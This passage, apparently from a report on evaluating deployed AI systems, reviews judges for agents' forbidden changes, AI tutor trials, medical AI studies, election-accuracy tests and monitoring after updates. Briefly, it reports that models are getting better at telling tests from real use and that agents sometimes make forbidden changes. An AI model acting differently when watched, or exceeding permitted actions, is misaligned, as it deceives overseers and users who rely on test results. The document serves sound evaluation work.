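The stronger judge was better, but giving it the policy made it so strict that it marked most of the good conversations as failures. The simple rule did well partly because it used information about which tasks called for a change, which a deployer would have to write down for each type of request. The rule also cannot detect when an agent makes a permitted change incorrectly, such as booking the wrong flight, so it can supplement a judge but not replace one.

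Eleven forbidden changes are too few to estimate rates precisely, and both labellers, one of them Im, worked at the same organisation. The answer key may also contain errors. Both labellers finally accepted nine conversations that it had marked as failures, and Kirgis and colleagues found many faulty tasks in a similar airline test. A more basic problem is that the labellers applied the policy too differently for a judge to be calibrated to it. Using the same written policy, they agreed on whether the agent had complied in only 65% of conversations, and in 74% after a meeting to clarify the criteria.

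Im also tried automatic checks that reviewed each change before the agent made it. These did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, which occurred in 11.1% of conversations without the checks. In one conversation, a check rejected a valid request because it read only the first 800 characters of a record, and the order's status began at character 950. The final score would have shown only that the request failed, so finding the cause required testing inside the application, as SoftServe did at the hospital.

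### The case for a pause in policing

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, doubt that such tests can assure safety at all. They start from the difference between narrow tools and open-ended text. A face-matching system is right or wrong about whether two photographs show the same person, but there is no settled standard for a correct summary of a witness statement. A summary may leave out what matters even if every sentence is true, or it may call one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed".

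Relins and Birks argue that without such a standard, experts have no agreed criteria to apply and can infer little about one use from findings on another. Human oversight cannot make up for this, because an officer can find the errors in an analysis only by already knowing the right answer or by redoing the work, which cancels the time saved. Relins and Birks therefore want police forces to prefer narrow tools where feasible, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models. The pause would last until an independent body with regulatory powers decided that methods and findings existed for particular policing tasks.

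Singapore's pilot partly supports the premise about correctness. The hospital's polyp count is right or wrong, whatever kind of model produced it. Relins and Birks argue that a tool built on a general-purpose model should count as general-purpose, however narrowly it is packaged. That is reasonable for the model's tendencies, such as fluently inventing details, but whether a question has a right answer depends on the question. The bank's emails fall in between, because a reviewer can check them for promises about returns, but whether they are "engaging" is a matter of opinion. The airport had no accepted threshold. In Malaysia, testers of a customer-service chatbot found a "grey zone" between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which depended on cultural norms and legal precedents, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025).

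Some police tasks are easier to check than others. A date of birth copied from a form is easy to check, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether a summary of a domestic abuse report conveys the danger, even when a colleague wrote it. Supervisors could still compare summaries by officers and by a model, without knowing which was which, and count the omissions they consider serious. This would show whether the model was worse than current practice, though it would not produce a perfect standard.

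The pilot counts against the claim that expert evaluation lacks criteria, since specialists supplied criteria for particular tasks. But it supports the complaint that evidence does not accumulate. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, and another bank can copy PwC's method but cannot learn how often the email tool failed. Relins and Birks cite Singapore's AI Verify initiative as a partial precedent for the body they want, but the pilot's organisers had no power to stop an application that did badly.

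The pilot provides almost no evidence on human oversight. Twelve of the 17 applications kept a person in the loop, but the tests mostly examined the applications' outputs, not whether that person would notice a mistake. The argument that checking means redoing the work does not always hold. SoftServe suggests citing the source text for each fact, which would let a doctor check a polyp count in seconds. Citations do not show what a summary has left out, though, and omissions are among the errors that worry Relins and Birks most. A test with planted errors, like the railway's, could measure how many of them reviewers catch.

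The pilot also cannot show that tested applications are safe to use. Its deployers were volunteers, who may be more careful than most, and it did not measure harm afterwards. Reviewers in a Stanford hospital pilot did rate the potential harm from AI-written discharge summaries, and Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports that none of it was severe. In Singapore, 16 of the 17 applications already had users, seven of them in a limited release, so testing came after deployment, which Relins and Birks object to.

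Their case for a pause is strongest for tasks where a mistake could deprive someone of liberty or safety and nobody can define a correct output in advance, such as writing a summary that helps decide whether a child is at risk. It is weaker for copying details from forms. They would answer that the stakes of a routine task can rise later, because a supervisor may use a routine incident summary to make a decision about a vulnerable person. A force that exempted routine tasks from a pause would therefore have to control where the output went. For the riskier tasks, it could run the model on closed cases, where an error affects no live decision, and compare the results with what officers wrote and what later happened.

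## Trials of whether the tool helps people

An AI tutor is effective if pupils learn more with it than they would have learned without it. A deployer's test can show that the tutor explains fractions correctly and gives hints instead of answers, but not that it is effective. Nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without the tutor over the same term, so researchers have to estimate its effect by comparing pupils who use it with pupils who don't.

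A study's result depends partly on which pupils the tool's users are compared with. In the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. (The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread.) The organisation that commissioned the study equated this to three extra months of learning. But pupils who keep practising all year may be keener on maths, and might have scored higher even without Goblins. A randomised trial removes this problem by letting chance decide who gets the tool.

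### How a trial works

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, drawing on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Suppose the school service wants to apply them to its AI tutor.

It begins by deciding whether to assign pupils, classes or whole schools. If it splits a class, pupils with the tutor may share it with those without, and the teacher may change the lesson for everybody. Assigning whole classes avoids most of this. But classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike, so each one adds less information than an unrelated pupil would. A trial of n pupils is roughly as precise as one with this many unrelated pupils:

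n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 1,800 pupils in 60 classes of 30, and ρ = 0.15, the trial is only as precise as one with about 336 unrelated pupils.

Researchers should also describe what pupils in the comparison group use instead of the tool, because the result depends on it. An AI tutor that works better than a worksheet may be no better than good practice software. Pupils in the comparison group may also use ChatGPT at home, which shrinks the difference between the groups, so researchers should monitor that use.

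As with fairness tests, the service should register its plan in advance, including the primary outcome, the one measure that will decide the result. AI can change what a measure means. For example, marks for homework done with an AI tutor reflect both the pupil and the tutor. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that AI improved students' performance while they had access to it, but had mixed effects once they worked without it. An exam taken without AI is therefore a better measure of learning than homework done with it.

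The service should record the model's version, prompts and settings, and keep them the same throughout the trial if it can. If the developer updates the model partway through, the result will average the effects of two different versions.

In the analysis, researchers compare everyone assigned to the tutor with everyone assigned to usual teaching, including pupils who never opened the tutor. This is the intention-to-treat effect:

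effect = (average score if assigned to the tutor − average score if not)/standard deviation

Dropping the pupils who never used the tutor would cause the same problem as with Goblins, because people who choose to use a tool differ from those who don't. Researchers can instead estimate the effect on pupils who used the tutor by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share of assigned pupils who used it. If that effect is 0.10 and half the assigned pupils used the tutor, the estimate for those pupils is 0.20. This assumes that being assigned the tutor made no difference to pupils who never used it, and that nobody in the comparison group had it.

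The *Principles* also gives a template for reporting the result. A claim should name the population, the tool, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the period, rather than just state that "AI tutoring works". For new causal claims, the paper proposes requiring a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines leads to better trials, and a small deployer would struggle to meet them all.

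### Three tutors and three results

Three trials reported in 2026 show how much results can depend on the setting. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers incorporated Guided Learning, a Gemini feature, into maths lessons. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee of Khan Academy's practice platform together with its tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a study assistant that the University of Maryland built for its own courses.

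| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Unit of assignment | Class | Year group within a school | Instructor |
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro (both 2025) | Khanmigo, launched in 2023 with GPT-4 | GPT-4o (2024) |
| Comparison | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
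| Use | 69% reached the 12 hours requested | Typical pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Outcome | Independent maths test | District's regular maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 after eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 within the same course, −0.29 overall |

In Sierra Leone, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini as a tutor during lessons. Teachers set the learning goals and wrote starting prompts, and the class discussed the work afterwards. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training alone cannot explain the gain. A separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

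The gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Some pupils also missed tests. The AEA RCT Registry, where the researchers registered their plan, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test but only 1,423 in the balanced panel. Absences would distort the result if they differed between the groups. The trial also changed the lesson plan along with the software, so it cannot separate Gemini's contribution from that of structured pair work. Google and Fab AI accept this when they call the approach integrated.

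The Tennessee pupils used Khan Academy in daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. They practised for about half an hour a week but rarely asked the tutor for help. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

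The gains may come from the practice rather than from the AI tutor, Khanmigo. Each hour on the platform raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the tutor found gains of 0.005 per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Khanmigo may still have helped, but the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the practice software because assignment changed both together. Most comparison pupils also had other practice software, so the small gain does not show how much the platform helps compared with no software.

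Pupils left the remedial programme when their scores improved, so excluding those who left would have removed many of the pupils the programme had helped most. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept them all in the analysis. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasises a higher figure of 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. That is roughly the second-year effect, 0.084, divided by the 61% of pupils still in the programme. It is reasonable to estimate the effect on participants, but 0.14 is too high if pupils who had left kept some of the benefit.

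### Why the Maryland result is hard to read

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that hardly anyone used the Maryland assistant, so the fall of 0.37 standard deviations is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Only two instructors finished the term with the setting that guides students towards an answer. In the default setting, the assistant gave the answer directly. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11% were about practice or test preparation.

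By the participant formula, if the entire fall of 0.29 standard deviations came from the 15% of students who used the assistant, they would have lost an average of 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations. A fall that large would take an average student to the bottom 3% of the class, which is hard to believe of a tool that many students opened only once.

Access may have affected students in other ways. Liu and colleagues found that recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes, assignments and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations in sections of the same course. Instructors may have run their courses differently once they had the assistant, or students may have taken its arrival as permission to use other chatbots. The overall fall in grades could also be due to chance, because it was only marginally significant and each group had only 15 instructors. The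 instructors also knew which group they were in, and course grades depend on how each instructor marks.

The trial is therefore weak evidence that using the assistant harms students. It was still useful to the university, whose provost had asked for a trial before the assistant was offered to all 40,000 students. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university was still delaying a wider release.

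*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the opposite result, from a trial with a different design and outcome measure. Instructors designed their own uses of AI, and the researchers measured learning mainly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). These instructors had probably thought about what students should do with the AI, whereas the Maryland instructors mostly left the default in place. Neither this result (p = 0.019) nor the one from Sierra Leone (p = 0.029) meets the stricter threshold in the *Principles*, so both need repeating.

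### Who gained, and what made the difference

In Sierra Leone, the tool raised average results but widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils. The effect rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial maths skill. This implies a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average, and only 0.06 for one who started equally far below. In Maryland, the estimated losses among students who were the first in their family to attend university were more than twice those of other students. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups in Tennessee, but their trial could have detected only large ones.

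Use was highest where teachers led it. This supports the idea that teachers made the difference but doesn't prove it, because the three trials also differed in country, age group, model, comparison and outcome. Trials that vary the support itself provide better evidence. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two in which primary-school pupils were given an AI reading platform to use either alone or with a person who encouraged them. Nearly half of the pupils left alone never used it, despite having dedicated time. Encouragement added one to four minutes a week, but use stayed low, and Oreopoulos and Low report that achievement did not rise.

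Making the tutor part of the exercise may work better than encouraging pupils to use it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports a smaller experiment in the same Tennessee district that varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made the next answer more accurate. On a later test, the most promising gains came when the tutor was part of a routine that required pupils to master each skill, though these gains were marginally significant.

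Trials like these are a small part of the research. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford's AI Hub for Education, November 2026) counted 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in the Hub's March review. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) puts the total number of papers at 1,686, so about 3% qualified. Only five of the newly added studies of tools for students took place in US schools. *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026) reports clearer evidence of benefit for teachers. AI can save them time and help them give better feedback, but pupils' motivation can suffer when they know their teacher used it, an effect that a trial measuring only time saved would miss.

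### The model alone and the person using it

Health research offers an unusually direct comparison between a model's knowledge and how much people benefit from using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run from Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B or Command R+, or to a comparison group that used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. All three models date from spring 2024.

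When given the scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

The loss happened in the conversation, where people left out important symptoms and often failed to adopt the model's correct suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Simulated patients, played by another model, got better results than the human participants, so a clinic that tests only with simulated patients may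 overestimate its tool. However, the participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or give up sooner.

A tool for clinicians did better in Kenya. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied AI Consult, which the Nairobi clinic chain Penda Health built on GPT-4o. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician decides how to respond. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

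Those figures measure the quality of care, not patients' health. About 3.8% of patients in the AI group later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers worked from written records, so if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, the care could have looked better than it was. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the research. The health organisation PATH has since set up a randomised trial at Penda to measure patients' outcomes directly.

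Penda had to work to get clinicians to use the tool. Colleagues coached them, and managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red signal unresolved. Among clinicians with the tool, that share fell from 35–40% to about 20%. A hospital that bought the same software without the coaching could not expect the same reduction in errors.

### Whether a trial is out of date when it ends

Developers replace models faster than researchers can finish trials. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so it was more than a year old when the Maryland trial began, and by December 2026 several generations of models had followed it. A deployer could reasonably question whether GPT-4o's performance is still relevant.

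Some findings should matter little to a deployer because they depend on the models tested. The Oxford figures for the models alone describe three models from 2024, and a clinic can get new figures in an afternoon by giving the same scenarios to its current model. The size of the error reduction at Penda also depends on which mistakes GPT-4o could detect. A newer model might detect more of them, or raise different false alarms.

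Findings about how people use a tool can still hold after its model is replaced. For example, a pupil who sends no message gets no help, however good the tutor is. A change made during the Tennessee trial provides a partial check on this. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default soon after an exercise page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged it. A more accurate model would not by itself solve the similar problem of clinicians leaving red signals unread.

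Workflow findings can also become outdated. After the trial, Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to activate throughout practice, so the low use in Tennessee may not apply to the newer version. The Oxford result depends on both people and the model. People will probably keep leaving out symptoms, but a newer model may draw out the missing ones by asking better follow-up questions. The 2024 models already did well when tested alone, so finding out whether a newer model helps people more would require repeating the part of the trial that involves them.

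The alternatives available to the comparison group also change over time. An AI tutor that beat ordinary homework in 2024 might add little in 2026, when pupils in that group have strong free chatbots. A deployer reading an older trial should therefore check which model the researchers tested and what its own pupils or patients would use without the tool.

Researchers can also plan for model updates when they design a trial. The *Principles* recommends fixing the model's version, which gives a clear result, but for a version that may soon be unavailable. Google and Fab AI let the model change during their trial, so pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for about six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three. The result cannot show which version helped more, but it does reflect what a school gets when it adopts a service whose model is updated over time.

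*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam, to a human tutor, an AI tutor or no tutoring, and added new AI tutors as they became available. Learning gains with AI and human tutors were equivalent. Because the lesson format and tests stay the same, researchers can measure what a new model adds without building a new trial. They have to compare each new tutor's students with others who joined in the same period, since students who sign up in autumn may differ from those who signed up in spring.

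## Evidence from systems in use

A school may use an AI tutor for years after a trial of it ends. In that time pupils find new uses for it, teachers come and go, and the developer replaces the model. Evidence from ordinary use can reveal problems that arise only after the trial, but that evidence is divided among several organisations.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
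| Usage records | How often people use the tool, and for what | The deployer, and the developer if it runs the model |
| Outcome monitoring | What happened later, such as whether a patient returned | The deployer |
| Complaints | Harm that somebody noticed and chose to report | The deployer, sometimes a regulator |
| Incident reports | How a particular failure happened | The organisation where it happened, and any body it informs |
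| Outside checks | How a public version answers chosen questions | Journalists, researchers and non-profits |
| Surveys | What users believe about the tool | Whoever runs the survey |

Usage records can show whether earlier tests covered the tasks people use a model for. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* analysed 25,173 interactions from 3,913 people at an academic medical centre that gave its staff GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The most common task was writing professional communications, at 23.9%, while improving medical knowledge made up 12.5%. Researchers mostly tested other tasks than writing communications. OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare* summarises a review of studies from 2022 to 2024, of which almost 45% assessed medical knowledge and only 5% used real patient data. A hospital could use its own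 records to weight test scores by task, but the records would not show whether a letter was correct or what the patient did after reading it.

### What ten reported errors mean

Suppose two clinics each receive ten reports of wrong replies to patients in a year. The smaller clinic sent 1,000 replies, and its staff notice and report half of all errors. The larger one sent 100,000, and its staff notice and report a tenth. The error rate is

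reported errors/(number of uses × share of errors noticed and reported)

This gives 10/(1,000 × 0.5), or 2%, for the smaller clinic and 10/(100,000 × 0.1), or 0.1%, for the larger. Ten reports can therefore result from error rates that differ by a factor of 20. If the larger clinic trained its staff and they began to notice a fifth of errors, reports would double to 20 even though the tool had not changed. A manager who judged the tool by the number of reports would think it had become worse.

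A clinic that has two separate sources of error reports can estimate what share of errors people notice, much as ecologists estimate the number of animals in the wild. Suppose nurses find 40 errors in a month, patients complain about 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. Patients caught 12 of the nurses' 40, or 30%. If they also caught 30% of the errors that the nurses missed, their 30 complaints are 30% of all errors, so the total is about 100. The clinic knows of 58, so about 42 went unnoticed. The true total is probably higher, because obvious errors are likely to be on both lists and subtle ones on neither.

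Reviewing a set number of cases avoids relying on people to report errors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 model outputs that accompanied red alerts to clinicians. They judged 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. The combined rate of 4.2% applies only to red alerts. The experts also judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, a much larger problem that a count of the model's errors would have missed.

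### The gap between tests and use

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in the real world. They give three reasons: many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, good scores do not reliably predict what happens with real users, and nobody can test every future use. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

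In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar. Another study, according to Bengio and colleagues, found "clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions".

The original paper for that second study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* by Bhimani, Miller and colleagues (2025), reports that 6,234 American nurses and doctors evaluated more than 307,000 calls with an AI agent for patient education, follow-up and administrative support. The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the fourth. Hippocratic AI makes the agent and developed the evaluation method, and Bhimani is the company's co-founder and chief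 medical officer.

In these calls, clinicians talked to the agent as a patient would and flagged safety concerns before it was deployed, as Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) explain in a later paper from the company, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*. The study is therefore a very large pre-release test. It shows that such testing can find errors, but it cannot show how far test results differ from behaviour in use.

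Mukherjee and colleagues report results from use across more than ten million patient calls. They put the newest version's rate of correct advice at 99.9% and its rate of severe harm at 0.00%. A severe harm rate of 0.004% would also round to 0.00%, but would mean 400 cases in ten million calls. The figures also depend on the company's reviewers and automated raters detecting each error. For one early version, the company has published two rates of correct advice, 96.79% in 2025 and 93.23% in 2026, so a hospital should ask which calls each figure covers.

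The Oxford trial is better evidence of the evaluation gap. In it, models alone identified conditions far better than people did with the models' help. But the trial was still an experiment with invented scenarios, as was the study of warm-sounding models. Researchers found both problems by testing, so developers could also look for them before release. Part of the gap therefore comes from the choice of tests. It is difficult to say how much would remain after better testing, partly because, as Bengio and colleagues note, there is little incident reporting and monitoring.

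### Which Claude gave the wrong answer?

Outside checks can provide evidence that companies have not published. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven AI services voters' questions, worded exactly as in popular Google autocomplete searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

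Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, according to McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The company said that part of the test used the interface developers use to build their own products, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had compared answers from that interface with answers from the Claude website and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, describes this as a separate internal comparison.

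Anthropic's objection is plausible. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports companies raising the same point about an earlier test, and Anthropic had said then that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first. But if the non-profit's comparison was sound, the missing safeguards made little difference in 2026. Publishing separate error rates for each interface, based on the same questions asked on the same day, would settle this. If each interface supplied half the answers, an overall error rate of 33% could mean 33% on both, or 50% on one and 16% on the other.

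A voter using the Claude website needs the website's rate, while a newspaper building a voting guide through the developer interface needs that interface's rate and must also test its own instructions and search tool. A result reported only for "Claude" is too vague for either of them. Testers should report the model's version, the interface, the instructions, whether web search was on, the language and the date.

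In this test, 32% of the answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had recently changed the website's default instructions to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, so a test from before that change may not describe the product that voters used on election day.

Testers also have to state what they measured. Before the midterms, Anthropic tested two models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, on more than 600 election prompts and reported that they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. These figures don't rule out a high error rate, because a model can search and still give last year's deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections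 contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides.

These tests do not show how many voters were misled, because the testers do not know how often people ask such questions. Anthropic said requests for advice on who or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. That figure leaves out questions about deadlines and polling places. Anthropic could count those too, and multiplying the count by an outside tester's error rate would give a rough estimate of how many answers were wrong.

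### When records show only that someone followed a rule

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues that people often treat records kept for regulators or for routine monitoring as evidence of how well a system performs. Its main example is self-driving cars. California required companies testing them to report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre, even if its cars are worse. US crash reports have similar problems. They do not give the miles driven, several reports may describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they learn about crashes.

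A study of the robotaxi company Waymo did better by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver against benchmarks for human drivers. The mileage made it possible to calculate crash rates, but the result applies only to similar roads and conditions. Waymo, which has the best data, was also involved in the analysis and has an interest in the result. The paper does not reject such studies, since often only the operator knows the mileage. It recommends that operators be open about their definitions and methods, and that independent researchers repeat the work where they can.

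The paper's remedy is an "evaluation contract", a statement of what has to be true before records can support a comparison. Imagine that a clinic's log shows a nurse approved every AI-drafted reply. This is good evidence that the clinic followed its procedure, but the nurse may have approved drafts without reading them. To claim that its replies are safer than before, the clinic would have to:

- define a dangerous reply;
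- count all the replies it sent, and say which patients and hours they cover;
- explain who looked for errors, and how;
- compare the result with replies that staff wrote without the tool.

Writing this into the contract does not supply missing data. A clinic that never recorded errors before it bought the tool has no baseline, but the contract would at least make that clear before anyone claimed an improvement.

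### Studying a tool where people use it

The context specification that Holmes and colleagues applied to a railway is the first of six stages in *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026): Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. The paper's example is a school where people worry that teachers and pupils will let a chatbot make decisions for them.

In the first stage, evaluators consult teachers, school leaders and the community, and decide to observe whether people review the chatbot's work less and defer to it more. They then choose methods and recruit teachers with different levels of experience from different schools. The trial might record whether a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the lesson's goals before using it. Evaluators compare the quizzes, chat transcripts and teachers' follow-up actions with automated tests of the same situations, then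 explain the findings to the school in plain language.

The last stage is monitoring. A district might look for differences between schools, and a school might check whether staff training affects how teachers use the chatbot. Classroom monitoring could track changes in teaching and in pupils' motivation. Software can collect usage patterns and test results, but people have to interpret them. For example, if teachers edit fewer quizzes, the quizzes may have improved or the teachers may have stopped reading them. Schwartz and colleagues also want schools to collect no more data than they need, so that monitoring does not become constant surveillance of pupils and staff.

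CIRCLE's main attraction is that schools using the same definitions could combine their findings. This would help with the problem in Singapore's pilot, where each deployer learned mostly about its own tool. But the classroom example is an illustration without results. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams could not sustain it alone.

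### Hours saved and work done

Surveys are much cheaper. But a scientist who says that AI saves five hours a week has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it, and may forget time spent correcting the output.

Even an accurate estimate of time saved would not show how much faster the laboratory's research had become. If AI helps the scientists produce hypotheses faster than they can test them, the pace of research is limited by how quickly they can run experiments. To measure the benefit, the laboratory could count completed experiments and later corrections, ideally in a randomised comparison of teams with and without the tool.

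Schwartz and colleagues criticize more harshly the surveys in which executives estimate the return on their AI spending. They argue that the answers are more likely to reflect expectations, and the story a company wants to tell, than changes in its operations. Scientists describing their own week are better placed to judge than executives are, and a survey is a sensible way to learn where they think backlogs are forming.

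Low response rates can also distort self-reports. In a pilot that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, 1,627 patients agreed to calls from the AI agent to help them prepare for a colonoscopy. Only 460 rated how likely they were to recommend the service, giving it an average of 8.65 out of 10. Patients who disliked the calls may have hung up before being asked for a rating. A high rating also does not show that patients prepared properly. The hospital could measure that by counting how many had to repeat the procedure.

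### Retesting after an update

A deployer's test results apply to the configuration it tested. If the developer replaces the model, the new one may be better on average but worse at something the deployer relies on. A new filter or default instruction can have the same effect without any change to the model's name. A deployer should therefore keep using the same version where the developer allows it, and retest the finished application both on a schedule and after announced updates.

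The simplest way to detect a change in a model is to keep asking it the same questions. Sarah Cen and colleagues put 12,000 questions about the 2024 US presidential election to a dozen models almost daily, collecting more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). A clinic could do this with 400 saved questions from patients. Suppose the old version answers 372 correctly and the new one 368. The new version might have corrected 13 old errors and made 17 new ones. McNemar's test gives (|17 − 13| − 1)²/30, or 0.3, far below the 3.84 needed for significance, so there is no good evidence of an overall decline. A doctor should still read the 17 new errors, because one of those answers could recommend a dangerous dose.

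Some answers would have changed even without the update. The clinic can estimate how many by running the old version twice before it switches. If 25 of the 400 results differ between those two runs, 30 differences after the update would not be unusual.

Live monitoring can detect changes that the saved questions miss. Say nurses normally rewrite 12% of 1,000 drafts a week. The range to expect from chance is roughly

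12% ± 3 × √(0.12 × 0.88/1,000)

or 9% to 15%, so a week at 18% needs investigation. At a clinic with only 50 drafts a week, chance alone could push the rate to nearly 26%, so it would have to combine several weeks or rely more on its saved questions. If performance on the saved questions has also fallen, the application has probably changed. If it has not, the cause may be new kinds of question from patients, new staff or new rules. The clinic also has to keep its answer key current.

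A clear change in a monitored rate can have more than one explanation. Between June and August 2025, as Hippocratic AI moved to a new version of its agent, the share of calls that needed a transfer to a person or a review within 24 hours fell from 3.4% to 0.77%. The new version might have made fewer needless referrals or missed more emergencies. Mukherjee and colleagues report that errors in deciding when to refer a call also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%, which supports the first explanation. But the calls may also have differed between June and August. A deployer can rule out that explanation by sending a random tenth of calls to the new version and the rest to the old one, then comparing the two over the same weeks.

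## Setting outcome measures when sectors differ

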